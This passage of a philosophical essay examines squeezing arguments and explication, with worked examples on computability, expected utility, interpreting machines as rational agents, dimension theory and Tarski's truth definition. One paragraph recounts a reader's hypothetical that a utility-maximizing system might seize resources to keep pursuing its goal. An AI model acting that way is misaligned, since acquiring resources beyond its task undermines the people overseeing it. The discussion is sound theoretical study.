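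The philosopher Hartry Field presented Kreisel's argument as a result about the intuitive notion of validity. Smith objects that there is no single notion of that kind. Consider "The cup contains some water, so it contains some H₂O molecules." The premise arguably cannot be true without the conclusion, but people may disagree about whether that makes the argument valid. They may also disagree about whether a contradiction implies everything, including statements that have nothing to do with it. Smith thinks that our untutored ideas do not answer such questions, and proposes that we distinguish three levels:

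| Level | Validity | Computability |
|---|---|---|
| Loose ideas | Various hunches about what follows from what | Whatever people or machines can work out, as in familiar examples |
| Semi-technical concept | No reinterpretation makes the premises true and the conclusion false | A limited agent could find the value by simple steps, given unlimited time and paper |
| Exact concept | Having a proof in a given system, or being true in every set-theoretic model | Being recursive, or computable by a Turing machine |

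A squeezing argument can connect the second level to the third, but it cannot start from the first. Someone who believes that premises must be relevant to the conclusion will reject the first step of Kreisel's argument, because standard logic contains proofs from a contradiction to any conclusion. Similarly, someone who considers a function computable only if we could finish the computation will deny that every recursive function is computable. Both understand logic and arithmetic but have developed the same loose ideas in a different direction.

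In Smith's view, the move from loose ideas to a semi-technical concept is not arbitrary, but it does more than spell out what we meant all along. After that move, the concept needs no further sharpening because its extension is already fixed.

Kreisel would probably have disagreed with part of this. As Dean and Kurokawa report, he accepted that we know more about validity after relating it to proofs and models, but denied that this shows the concept "was vague before". The two views are closer than they sound, because Kreisel already started from Smith's second level. He was interested in validity as mathematicians had used it since about the middle of the nineteenth century, and said little about validity in everyday conversation. The views differ over whether anyone had to choose that reading, and the existence of rival logics that require premises to be relevant to the conclusion is some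 evidence that someone did.

### Squeezing computability

Kreisel thought that Turing's analysis was convincing as it stood. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again*, goes further, arguing that a squeezing argument can prove Church's thesis, though he acknowledges that this is a minority view. He points out that textbooks already prove things about the informal concept of computability, which many logicians hold to be impossible. For example, they prove that some computable functions are not primitive recursive. The primitive recursive functions are, roughly, those that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is set before they start. They can be listed by a rule as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Let g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. This function differs from f₁ at 1, from f₂ at 2, and so on through the list, so it is not primitive recursive. But anyone can compute g(n) by finding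 the nth function on the list, working out its value at n, and adding one. Everyone calls this result a theorem, although its proof relies on an informal idea of what anyone can compute.

For the squeeze, Smith takes being recursive as the sufficient condition, which nobody disputes, because a Turing machine can compute any recursive function and a patient clerk could follow the machine's table. The necessary condition is harder to find. It can't be computability on a Turing machine, because Turing's tape has a fixed shape, while a real clerk inserts extra pages, throws away old working and rearranges the rest. This freedom might let the clerk compute something that the machine can't. Smith had already remarked in *Church's Thesis after 70 Years* (2007) that no analysis of the concept could rule out this possibility, and that ruling it out takes a theorem.

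He therefore uses much looser conditions, which the Russian mathematicians Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspenskii worked out in the 1950s. Symbols of finitely many kinds sit in cells, which arrows connect into a network of any shape. Only a limited number of arrows lead out of each cell. At each step, a patch of limited size is active. A finite set of instructions can replace this patch with a different one, including new cells and connections, and then activate another patch within a limited distance. These limits are fixed for any one procedure but can be as large as one likes.

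This is only a necessary condition, so it may let in too much as long as it leaves nothing out. It allows a single step to alter a patch the size of a galaxy, which would be absurd in a definition of simple steps. A procedure that violated these conditions would have to, for example, use infinitely many basic symbols or demand an attention span that grows without limit as the work goes on, and no agent with fixed abilities could follow it. The last step of the argument is again a theorem: any function computed by a procedure that meets these conditions is recursive. In outline, every stage of the work is finite, so one can encode it as a single number. Elementary arithmetic then gives the code for each stage, and a search finds the first stage at which the work has stopped.

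The argument still relies on Turing's appeal to intuition, because the second premise is a judgment about what limited agents can do. But it makes that judgment easier to accept, because with Kolmogorov and Uspenskii's theorem, readers no longer have to agree with Turing that the shape of the paper is inessential.

De Benedetto argues that Turing and Kolmogorov sharpened the same informal concept in different ways, rather than Kolmogorov simply giving a more generous version of Turing's analysis. Turing asked what a human calculator can do, and Kolmogorov asked what an algorithm is. Carnap's two stages, clarifying the explicandum and then replacing it, cannot show this difference because both men began with the same clarified concept. De Benedetto therefore adds a stage of semi-formal sharpening between Carnap's two stages, which yields two different concepts here.

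In 1980 the logician Robin Gandy analyzed machines instead of clerks. A machine can work in many places at once, so the limits of human sight and memory no longer apply. Gandy replaced them with two assumptions from physics: no influence travels instantaneously, and there is a lower limit on the size of a machine's parts. Smith's second level therefore contains more than one concept. Turing, Kolmogorov and Gandy all worked with concepts close to mathematics, and it was a further discovery that their definitions agree on which functions are computable.

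### How much of the closeness was there beforehand

The semi-technical concept can help explain why Turing's definition succeeded only if it existed before the definition, and much of it did. In 1900 the German mathematician David Hilbert asked for a process that would determine, in a finite number of operations, whether any given equation of a certain type has a solution in whole numbers. His student Heinrich Behmann went further in 1921. He wanted complete instructions for settling any mathematical statement by a deterministic calculation, and described this as eliminating thinking "in favor of mechanical calculation". In 1935 Turing attended lectures in Cambridge by Max Newman, who later recalled explaining there that a constructive process is a purely mechanical one. These logicians were working on a particular problem about mechanical decision methods, and they left Turing with a much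 narrower concept than the ordinary idea of calculating.

But they had not finished narrowing it. Shapiro argues that computability still had open texture in the early 1930s, and one unsettled question was whether a computable function had to be feasible to compute. The Ackermann function is recursive, but its values grow so fast that computing its value for the inputs 5 and 5 would take more particles than the universe contains. In some early debates about Church's thesis, prominent mathematicians denied that such functions are computable. Others had already set feasibility aside. In 1903 the American philosopher Charles Peirce described a logical procedure so routine that a machine could perform it, and added that it was too complex to be practicable. Past usage supported both views, and the theory of computability followed Peirce in setting feasibility aside.

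The other question concerned partial functions, which have no value for some inputs. Consider a function that takes a computer program and gives 1 if the program eventually stops, but has no value if the program runs forever. This function is computable on the modern definition, because one can run the program and write 1 if it stops. If the program runs forever, the calculation never gives an output, as the definition requires. The philosophers Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley object that a proper algorithm should also indicate when there is no value. By their standard the function is not computable, because no machine can tell, for every program, whether it will run forever. The two definitions therefore cover different functions, and Shapiro thinks earlier usage favored neither.

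Logicians kept the modern definition because it was fruitful. The argument about g shows that no rule can list all and only the computable functions that have a value for every input, since one could always construct another. The argument fails for partial functions, because if fₙ(n) has no value, neither does fₙ(n) + 1, so g may already be on the list. A rule can list all the computable partial functions, and much of the later theory depends on this. Smith's squeezing argument does not bear on the choice of definition, since he restricts it to functions that have a value for every number.

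Mathematicians have also had concepts that were about well-defined objects but had no single reading. "Polyhedron" was one, and Shapiro discusses another, "same size" for infinite collections. Euclid held that the whole is greater than the part, which implies that there are fewer even numbers than whole numbers. But we can pair every whole number with its double, with none left over, which suggests that there are equally many. Georg Cantor's theory of infinite sets, now standard, keeps the pairing principle and gives up Euclid's. Shapiro cites work by the philosopher Paolo Mancosu showing that a theory that keeps Euclid's principle and gives up pairing can also be consistent, although it is less elegant. Whole numbers are as well defined as any input to a calculation, so a concept can lack a single meaning even when its objects are exact. Hilbert, Behmann and their successors had to settle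 the meaning of computability as a separate step.

An explication can also succeed without a mathematical starting point. "Warm" is a word for a bodily sensation, so no theorem could have bounded its extension between those of two exact concepts. Physicists relied on thermometers instead, and temperature became one of the most useful concepts in physics.

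## Which parts of agency are already half mathematical

Decision theorists have narrowed one part of agency, preference, about as far as logicians had narrowed calculation by 1936. In ordinary speech, someone who prefers tea to coffee may enjoy it more, think it healthier, or order it more often. Decision theorists keep only a comparison between two options, and describe the options exactly enough to prove theorems about them. Other parts of agency, such as having a goal at all, have not been narrowed as far.

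### Consistent preferences

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern treated every option as a lottery, meaning a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. They proposed axioms for comparing lotteries, which textbooks now usually give as four:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
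- Continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: if L is better than M, then a chance of L with N otherwise is better than the same chance of M with N otherwise.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that someone's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility function u such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

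Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C. By continuity, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B, say a 0.7 chance of A and a 0.3 chance of C. If we set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, then u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

We can use this number to predict other choices. An even chance of A or B has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, so the person will prefer it to a 0.8 chance of A with a 0.2 chance of C. The prediction depends on independence, which lets us replace B inside the gamble with the equally good mixture of A and C. The even chance of A or B is then as good as a 0.85 chance of A with a 0.15 chance of C. The choice of 1 for A and 0 for C was arbitrary. If A gets 30 and C gets 10, B gets 24 and all the predictions stay the same.

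Both sides of this equivalence are exact. The informal part is the claim that consistent preferences have to obey the axioms, and people have long disputed this, especially for independence. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices. Many people prefer a guaranteed one million to a gamble with a 0.89 chance of one million, a 0.10 chance of five million and a 0.01 chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 0.10 chance of five million to a 0.11 chance of one million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires 0.11 × u(1 million) to be more than 0.10 × u(5 million), and the second requires it to be less. One can conclude either that these people are inconsistent or that the independence axiom is too strict.

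Either way, the theorem makes "consistent preference" exact, but not "agent". It applies to anything that has preferences over lotteries, but doesn't provide a way to identify such things. Obeying the axioms also can't be necessary for agency, because adult humans, the clearest agents we know, often violate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes a field of models of effective behavior that weaken or reject the conditions of perfect rationality.

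### Why every policy maximizes something

Maximizing expected utility isn't sufficient for agency either. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* gives a general version of the objection that everything maximizes some utility function. For any policy, meaning a rule that gives an action for every possible history so far, there is a utility function that assigns 1 to each complete history in which every action follows the policy and 0 to every other history. Following the policy therefore guarantees a utility of 1, which is the maximum.

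For example, a machine presses left or right, observes a coin toss, and presses again. Its policy is to press left first, then right after heads and left after tails. Two of the eight possible histories follow this policy: left-heads-right and left-tails-left. If these two have utility 1 and the other six have utility 0, the policy's expected utility is 1. A machine that always pressed left would match the policy only after tails, so its expected utility would be 0.5.

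AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* notes that others had made the same point before Shah, and that even a creature that just twitches can be described as maximizing a utility function. One of Shah's readers worried that such a creature might still be dangerous, because it could seize resources to keep twitching. Shah replied that it depends on how the creature works. A robot with a random number generator wired to its motors will twitch until something breaks. A planner that wanted as many twitches as possible would try to prevent the breakdown. Both maximize a utility function, but only the planner has anything like a goal.

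The same freedom makes it hard to show that anyone's choices are inconsistent. Suppose a person chooses X over Y on Monday, Y over Z on Tuesday and Z over X on Wednesday. These choices violate transitivity only if Monday's Y and Tuesday's Y are the same outcome, and we can count them as different because they were available at different times and alongside different alternatives. Philosophers call this fine individuation. If it were always allowed, no sequence of choices could violate the axioms, and they would have no content.

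In a review of Shah's post, Kosoy accepted the construction but thought it missed the intended argument. Kosoy took the argument to be that a goal-directed agent must maximize expected utility, which Shah's construction doesn't affect. The converse, that whatever maximizes expected utility is goal-directed, is false unless we restrict the utility functions.

### Who restricts the utility function

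One restriction is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at a given time, not on how it came about. Someone might pay a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. This person ends up with an apple again and three cents less. That is a loss if utility depends only on fruit and money, but it may not be if the person also values the trading itself.

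But the restriction excludes too much. A tourist who flies around the world also ends up back home with less money, and we don't usually call that irrational. Shah points out that utility functions over such snapshots cannot capture everything we care about, and that we have no reason to assume an AI system would have such a function. As a compromise, a reader suggested that utility may depend on history, but that anyone who prefers an hour in one state to an hour in another must have the same preference for any other length of time. This would rule out Shah's all-or-nothing function but still allow many other utility functions that depend on history.

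Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued that training supplies the restriction. Developers reward AI systems for later outcomes, so training removes strategies that waste effort going in circles, and evolution does much the same to animals. A critic replied that this is a separate premise about what developers will do, and isn't part of any theorem about consistent choice. The critic gave the example of a class of teenagers running a pretend stock market, who will pass up easy profits if they only care about making the prices show funny numbers. Another reader answered that these teenagers would soon run out of play money, and more consistent players would then set the prices.

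Yudkowsky may well be right about AI systems trained to achieve outcomes, and AI Impacts similarly argues that coherence pushes systems toward goal-directed behavior. But neither argument defines a goal, and to say that training favors systems that care about outcomes, one already has to know which things count as outcomes. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* considers when it is a good idea, rather than merely possible, to model a system as maximizing utility. This gives the concept of a goal some content, but makes it depend on what is useful to the modeler.

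In each of these proposals, the theorist, the developer or the observer chooses the restriction, and the mathematics doesn't determine it. Turing also had to restrict what his clerk could do, but he argued for his limits from facts about clerks, and Kolmogorov and Uspenskii's much looser limits turned out to make exactly the same functions computable. Different restrictions on utility functions lead to different conclusions about the same behavior. For example, the tourist is pursuing a coherent goal if utility can depend on histories, but is throwing money away if it can't.

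### Reading a machine as a rational agent

A more ambitious definition covers beliefs and actions as well as preferences. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask when we can consistently interpret a machine's physical states as a rational agent's beliefs. The machine's output depends only on its internal state, and its next state depends, possibly with some randomness, on its present state and input.

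They compare the machine with a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the world is in some hidden state. At each step a decision-maker chooses an action, the world moves to a new hidden state with known probabilities, and the decision-maker receives an observation that gives some information about the new state. Each combination of hidden state and action has a reward. Solving a POMDP means choosing actions that maximize the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

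On Biehl and Virgo's definition, a machine together with such a problem is an agent if one can assign to each machine state m a belief ψ(m), which is a probability distribution over the hidden states, so that two conditions hold:

1. Whenever an input takes the machine from m to m′, ψ(m′) is the belief that Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives for someone who started with ψ(m), took the machine's action and received that input.
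2. The machine's output in state m is the optimal action for someone with the belief ψ(m).

For example, suppose a machine has a dial that moves up one notch when it receives a click and down one notch when it receives a buzz. Its lamp is green when the dial is at zero or above, and red when it is below. In the decision problem, a coin stays under either a green cup or a red cup. A click is three times as likely as a buzz if the coin is under the green cup, and a third as likely if it is under the red one. The reward is 1 for every step at which the lamp is the same color as the cup covering the coin.

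| Dial | Belief that the coin is under the green cup | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1/4 | red |
| 0 | 1/2 | green |
| 1 | 3/4 | green |
| 2 | 9/10 | green |

At dial position 1, the odds in favor of green are 3 to 1. Another click multiplies them by 3, giving 9 to 1, or a probability of 9/10, and the dial correctly moves to 2. The lamp always shows the likelier cup (at zero, both colors are equally good). Both conditions hold, so the dial is a rational agent for this problem.

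The interpretation has to be consistent, but it need not be true. Biehl and Virgo allow an agent to have a wrong model of its surroundings, so the dial would still qualify if there were no coin and the clicks were noise. But they require exact updating. If the dial has a stop at 10, another click doesn't move it even though the belief should rise slightly, and the machine no longer solves the cup problem. An animal or a trained neural network that only approximates Bayes' theorem would fail for the same reason. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge this limit. They also assume that someone has already drawn the machine's boundary. They offer the definition as an example of the kind of answer they want and expect other choices to lead to other notions of agent.

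The same dial also fits problems with different goals. Suppose clicks are evidence for the red cup and the reward is for showing the wrong color. The dial is optimal for that problem too, so nothing inside it determines whether its goal is to find the coin or to miss it.

A version of Shah's construction applies to every machine that contains no randomness and has finitely many possible inputs. We can invent a world whose hidden state changes exactly as the machine's state does, with inputs arriving at random. Each machine state represents certainty that the world is in the matching hidden state, and these beliefs update correctly. We then set the reward to 1 for the output the machine produces in that state and to 0 for any other. The definition permits this because the hidden states and rewards are part of the interpretation and need not exist physically. So every clock and every simple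 thermostat is a rational agent for some decision problem.

The definition does exclude some machines, such as one that gets no information from outside and switches a lamp on or off by a genuinely random toss. Since neither result gives it any information about the hidden state, both results must stand for the same belief. An optimal policy gives only one action for each belief, so this machine is not an agent for any problem. But it does qualify if the toss is replaced by a pseudorandom program, whose results look random but follow a fixed rule. People who ask whether a robot is an agent are not asking whether its choices are random or pseudorandom.

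Biehl and Virgo define an exact relation between a machine and a decision problem, and they apply the word "agent" to the pair. Once the problem is fixed, the relation has plenty of content. But the definition leaves open which decision problems we may use, just as the utility theorem leaves open which outcomes we may distinguish. Abel and colleagues would count both choices as parts of the frame, the prior choices relative to which something is an agent.

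Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, object that definitions like Biehl and Virgo's predict behavior without identifying the mechanism that causes it. They want a theory that distinguishes acts from mere happenings, and so explains how a system can initiate an act. They list four levels of agency: pursuing goals, switching between goals, generating new goals, and "agent-determinism", in which the agent itself determines what it does. In their view, discussions of morality and free will usually assume the fourth level, while definitions like Biehl and Virgo's begin at the first. They add that researchers may disagree about which level should count as agency. Unlike Turing's and Kolmogorov's concepts, these levels differ in extension. For example, a system that pursues a fixed goal and can never generate a new one is at the first level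 but not the third.

### What a squeezing argument would need

A squeezing argument for agency would need an exact sufficient condition and an exact necessary condition that provably coincide. Solving a POMDP is a natural candidate for the sufficient condition. That condition would have to be restricted to exclude the invented problems, and even then many people would deny that the dial is an agent.

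For the necessary condition, there is a recent candidate that its authors explicitly propose as one. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, endorse no single definition of agency. They sort systems into three classes by what they do to incoming information:

- Class I systems react without memory. The output is the input multiplied by some factor, plus noise, so one could work out the input from the output. Their examples include an electrical resistor and a simple reflex.
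- Class II systems have internal states and change the information in ways that one cannot reverse, but the rule by which they change it stays fixed.
- Class III systems also alter the rule itself as a result of their own past activity.

Kagan and colleagues hold that only class III systems can be agents, though not all class III systems are. They consider this better than judging by behavior, because systems that behave alike may work very differently inside.

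The thermostat shows that the boundaries between classes aren't yet firm. Kagan and colleagues put classical on/off thermostats in class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in class II, but "bang-bang" just means switching fully on or fully off. By their own formula, neither should be in class I, because we can't work out the room's temperature from knowing only that the heating is on.

The boundary between class II and class III is harder to repair because it depends on what we count as part of the rule. A neural network's connection strengths change while it learns, so it seems to belong in class III. But the procedure that changes them is usually fixed. If we count the connection strengths as part of the network's internal state, the network follows one unchanging rule and belongs in class II. Kagan and colleagues reject the view that agency depends on a frame, arguing that it could then no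 longer be an objective feature of a system, but their own hierarchy seems to need a frame too.

Even with a firm boundary, this necessary condition would contradict Biehl and Virgo's definition. If solving a POMDP is sufficient for agency and belonging to class III is necessary, then everything that solves a POMDP must belong to class III. But the dial solves one by a fixed rule, which puts it in class II, so at least one of the two conditions must be wrong. A chess program that searches through moves without learning from its games would also be in class II, although many people would say it pursues the goal of winning.

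The proof that the two conditions coincide would fail too, because class III contains things that nobody would call agents. A river, for example, is in class III because a flood reshapes its bed, and the new shape changes how the river carries the next rainfall. Kolmogorov and Uspenskii's generous condition turned out to admit nothing extra, but there is no reason to expect the same for agency.

We can make the necessary condition safer by weakening it, for instance by requiring only that a system's outputs depend on its inputs, and the sufficient condition safer by strengthening it until only beings very like adult humans qualify. But each change widens the gap that the theorem has to close. AI systems can now prove hard theorems, so if someone found two suitable conditions, proving that they coincide would probably not be the main obstacle. We still lack a pair of informal premises that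 people with different views of agency would accept, and better theorem provers do not supply those.

### Momentum or fitness

Agency may be the wrong sort of thing to treat mathematically. In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo compared intelligence with two other scientific concepts, momentum and evolutionary fitness. Physicists can describe momentum with precise equations and prove things about it. Fitness is just as central to biology, but biologists can't write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of its traits, because it depends on the whole organism and its environment. Ngo was skeptical of the view that intelligence is more like momentum, a mindset he called "realism about rationality". People with this mindset expect, for instance, that an ideal theory of decision-making exists, and they consider contradictory preferences a serious defect even when they cause no obvious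 harm.

Kosoy objected to the example, arguing that fitness is roughly an organism's expected number of descendants, which is quite precise under normal conditions and routinely used in biologists' mathematical models. There can be a simple theory of what evolution can do even though particular organisms are complicated. Similarly, there can be a fairly simple theory of which coastlines a planet might have, even though there is no simple equation for the coastline of Africa. Kosoy expects a theory of intelligence to help AI engineers in the way that complexity theory helps programmers. They could use it to learn what kinds of guarantee to expect, though it would not give them the best algorithm.

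Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, accepted the comparison with fitness but denied that it was discouraging, because biologists needed the theory of evolution even though its models make unrealistic assumptions, such as cleanly separated generations. Shah replied that engineers can only build on very precise abstractions. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can rely on the sum being right without thinking about the hardware, and in Shah's view a rough understanding of fitness has never supported anything comparable. Demski answered that an argument can also justify high confidence if it has only a few assumptions and each is very likely, as in computer security, where a good defense doesn't need an exact model of the attacker.

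*Something like realism about rationality*, a summary of the debate, distinguishes two claims. The first, which it associates with Ngo's original essay, is that there is no mathematical theory of rationality to discover. The second is that any such theory will be too imprecise to build on. This is closer to Shah's worry, and one could hold it while accepting everything Kosoy said about fitness.

Ngo later restated the objection in terms of limits. We understand what it means for one organism to be fitter than another, but "perfect fitness" seems to make no sense, and "perfect rationality" might not either. Demski partly agreed, but pointed out that some of the work Ngo had in mind was about reasoners with limited computing power. Ngo has since come to endorse something close to the realism that the essay criticized.

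A concept can have an exact definition even if its value is hard to find in particular cases. Computability has one, although no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program computes a value for every input. Fitness is also hard to calculate, but biologists broadly know what they are trying to calculate, because they have narrowed the idea of being well suited to life down to a count of descendants. Researchers who study agency have not agreed on a comparable quantity.

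Demski mentioned another difference from computability. The same functions are computable in every general-purpose programming language, but the choice of language affects what AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, believes and does. This is because AIXI favors hypotheses that a short program can express, and which programs are short depends on the language.

People who work on the theory of agents are still often encouraged by the example of computability. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, compares the field with computer science, where people could work out much of the theory without further experiments once they had the idea of a computing machine. One reader objected that computation may have been an exception, which we remember because it was so easy to formalize, and that it is weak evidence about intuitive ideas in general. Another reader listed further concepts that began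 with thought experiments or mathematics, including Einstein's analysis of simultaneity and information theory. But more examples of success can't rule out selection bias, since nobody keeps a matching list of the ideas that people failed to formalize.

*We are confused about agency* suggests biological life as a better comparison. Living things use many different mechanisms, but they share some principles, such as Darwinian evolution, and thermodynamics limits all of them. Biologists established this without first agreeing on whether viruses are alive. The utility theorem is already a result of this kind, because it applies to everything whose preferences satisfy the axioms, whether or not we call it an agent.

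## Agreeing on which things fall under the concept

People can disagree about what a concept means and still agree on which things it applies to. One person may think of a space's dimension as the number of coordinates needed to locate a point in it, and another as the number of independent directions in which one can move. Both will insist that a line has dimension 1, a plane 2 and ordinary space 3. Any acceptable definition has to reproduce verdicts like these, which form an extensional target. People can test a definition against this target without first settling what they mean by the word.

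The mathematician Karl Menger made this a general rule. Brun reports that he wanted a definition to cover everything that clearly falls under the old concept and nothing that clearly falls outside it. Carnap's standard was looser, since "piscis" excludes whales, which people had clearly counted as fish. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap regarded Menger's definition of dimension as a prototype of explication. In *Why the circle invited me*, Menger (1994) recalled that Carnap and two colleagues wanted him to attend meetings of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists, because they were interested in the method behind this work.

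### Dimension after Cantor and Peano

For a long time, few mathematicians saw any need to define dimension. *The crisis of intuition* (Beham 2010) traces the naive account back to Euclid, for whom a line has only length, a surface has length and breadth, and a solid also has depth. Mathematicians took it for granted that a square contains more points than a line. In the nineteenth century, Bernhard Riemann and Hermann Helmholtz identified dimension with the number of coordinates needed to locate a point.

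In 1878 Georg Cantor published a proof that the points of a square can be paired with the points of a line segment, with none left over on either side. One way to see this is to interleave the digits of a point's two coordinates. The point with coordinates 0.333… and 0.777… becomes 0.373737…, and reading alternate digits recovers both coordinates. (A full proof must also handle numbers that have two decimal expansions, such as 0.5 and 0.4999….) So a single number is enough to locate any point in a square.

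Cantor's pairing is discontinuous, meaning it separates some points that were close together. Five mathematicians soon tried to prove that no continuous pairing exists between objects of different dimension, but their arguments did not work beyond three dimensions. In 1890 Giuseppe Peano described a continuous curve that passes through every point of a square. It passes through some points more than once, so it isn't a one-to-one pairing, but it showed that requiring continuity alone would not fix the naive account.

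Mathematicians continued to judge that a square is two-dimensional, though they could have concluded that it is one-dimensional, and they looked for a better account of such judgments. In 1911 L. E. J. Brouwer proved that no pairing between spaces of different dimensions, such as the line and the plane, can be both one-to-one and continuous in both directions. The old judgments were therefore at least consistent with the new discoveries.

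The philosopher and mathematician Bernard Bolzano had already found a promising idea, which appeared in print in 1851, after his death. At any small distance from a point on a line, there are only a few separate neighboring points. A point on a surface has a whole line of neighbors at that distance, and a point inside a solid has a whole surface of them. Menger did not know of Bolzano's work. His first attempt at a definition started from disconnected sets, and he had to rethink it because of a counterexample by Wacław Sierpiński. In the early 1920s he and Pavel Urysohn independently arrived at a definition that builds up dimension one step at a time:

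1. The empty set has dimension −1.
2. A set has dimension at most n if each of its points lies in arbitrarily small neighborhoods whose boundaries meet the set in something of dimension at most n − 1.
3. A set has dimension n if its dimension is at most n but not at most n − 1.

For example, given a few scattered points, one can draw a small circle around any one of them that passes through no point of the set, so the set has dimension 0. The boundary of a short interval on a line consists of two points, so a line has dimension at most 1. The boundary of a small disc in the plane is a circle, so the plane has dimension at most 2. The boundary of a small ball in ordinary space is a sphere, so space has dimension at most 3. Showing that these dimensions are no lower is harder, because one has to rule out every other choice of neighborhoods.

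The definition also settles cases that most people have no opinion about. Every stretch of the number line, however short, contains fractions, but the set of all fractions has dimension 0 because we can surround any fraction with a short interval whose ends are irrational numbers, so the interval's boundary contains no fractions.

### Where definitions of dimension come apart

A definition that goes back to Henri Lebesgue counts overlaps instead. We can cover a line with short overlapping intervals so that no point lies in more than two of them. If we cover a plane with small patches arranged like the bricks in a wall, no point needs to lie in more than three, and in space the number is four. The dimension is always one less than this number. *Dimensions of Spaces* gives the exact version: a space has dimension at most n if every finite cover by open sets has a finite open refinement in which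 no point lies in more than n + 1 sets. (In a refinement, every set lies inside some set of the original cover.)

A third definition is like Menger and Urysohn's but draws boundaries around closed sets instead of single points. In *Cosmic Dimensions*, Dow and Hart call it a fundamental result that all three definitions agree on separable metrizable spaces. In these spaces one can define a distance, and some countable collection of points comes arbitrarily close to every point, as the fractions do on a line. Every subset of ordinary space, however irregular, is a space of this kind.

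The definitions can disagree about other spaces. Roy (1962), in *Failure of equivalence of dimension concepts for metric spaces*, gave an example of a space that has a distance but no such countable collection. Its dimension is 0 on the definition that draws boundaries around points, and 1 on the other two. Assuming a version of Martin's axiom, which the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute, Dow and Hart proved that the definitions also disagree about some spaces obtained from separable metric spaces by a continuous mapping.

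The original target does not help with Roy's space, because all three definitions give the right answers for lines, planes and solids, and nobody had a prior opinion about a space like this one. Adding general requirements is another way to try to settle such cases, but even Menger's five axioms for dimension single out one function only if they are applied to a wide enough range of unfamiliar sets. According to *Fractional Topological Dimension Function* (Tsuda and Hata, 1993), Menger proposed the axioms in 1929 and showed that only the usual function satisfies them for all subsets of the plane. But Tsuda and Hata found that for locally compact spaces alone, which include lines, planes and solids, other functions also satisfy the axioms, and some of these assign fractional dimensions.

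### Tarski's test for a definition of truth

A target can also cover cases whose verdicts nobody knows. In 1933 the logician Alfred Tarski wanted to define "true sentence" for a given language, and he stated a test that any such definition had to pass, called Convention T. For every sentence of the language, the definition must imply an equivalence like this one:

"Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.

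The left side names a sentence, and the right side translates it. The definition must also imply that nothing except sentences is true.

Philosophers disagree about whether truth consists in correspondence to the facts, coherence with other beliefs, or something else, but they can all accept the equivalence about snow. People who disagree about whether there is life on Mars can still agree that "Auf dem Mars gibt es Leben" is true if and only if there is life on Mars. If two definitions pass the test, both imply this equivalence, so the German sentence is true under both or under neither. The same argument works for every other sentence of the language, so Convention T fixes the extension of "true" without a list of true sentences.

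If a language had only a few sentences, one could pass the test by listing the equivalences. But "and" and "not" are enough to produce infinitely many sentences. Tarski therefore defined the truth of complex sentences through their parts. "A and B" is true exactly when A and B are both true, and "not A" is true exactly when A is not true. Together with the equivalences for "Es regnet" and "Es schneit", these rules imply that "Es regnet und es schneit" is true if and only if it is raining and snowing. Sentences with "all" and "some" require a further step, because their parts are not always complete sentences.

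Tarski suggested his definition as a way to use the word "true", and he believed it agreed with everyday usage. He published the test together with the definition, but people would have accepted long before then that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. They therefore agreed on the target before the definition existed, so the agreement could have been a precondition for it.

But it did not guarantee that a definition was possible. Suppose a language has a word for "true" that applies to its own sentences, and contains a sentence L that reads "L is not true". Convention T then requires that L is true if and only if L is not true, which is a contradiction. Each equivalence seems as harmless as the one about snow, yet no consistent definition can imply all of them. Tarski avoided the problem by defining truth for one language within a richer one, so that the first language has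 no word for its own truth. As a result, he had no single definition of truth for all languages.

### Three definitions of computability

Logicians in the early 1930s had no equivalent of Convention T for computability. They agreed about familiar examples such as addition, but had no test for whether a proposed definition covered every function that people can calculate by rule. Part of what persuaded them that the concept had a definite extension was convergence: definitions that looked very different turned out to cover the same functions. The calculation 2 + 3 shows how different they are:

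- Recursive functions: two equations, a(x, 0) = x and a(x, y + 1) = a(x, y) + 1, define addition. Using the second equation three times and then the first gives a(2, 3) = 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5.
- Lambda-definable functions: the number 2 is an instruction to apply some function twice, and 3 an instruction to apply it three times. Applying it three times and then twice more amounts to applying it five times. The calculator works this out by repeatedly substituting one expression into another.
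- Turing machines: the tape contains two strokes, a blank square and three strokes. The machine prints a stroke in the blank square and erases the last stroke, which leaves five.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Church and his student Stephen Kleene proved that the lambda-definable functions are the same as the recursive ones. Turing learned of Church's proposal while preparing his own paper for publication and quickly proved that his machines compute the same functions. Such proofs show how each kind of calculation can imitate the other. For instance, a machine can carry out the substitutions symbol by symbol.

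Kennedy (2021), in *Semantic content, the Incompleteness Theorems, and Gödel's reception of Turing's model*, argues that this agreement was not enough for the logicians of the time. Gödel remained unconvinced until he read Turing's analysis. He later wrote that in 1934 he had not been at all convinced that his concept of recursion covered all possible recursions.

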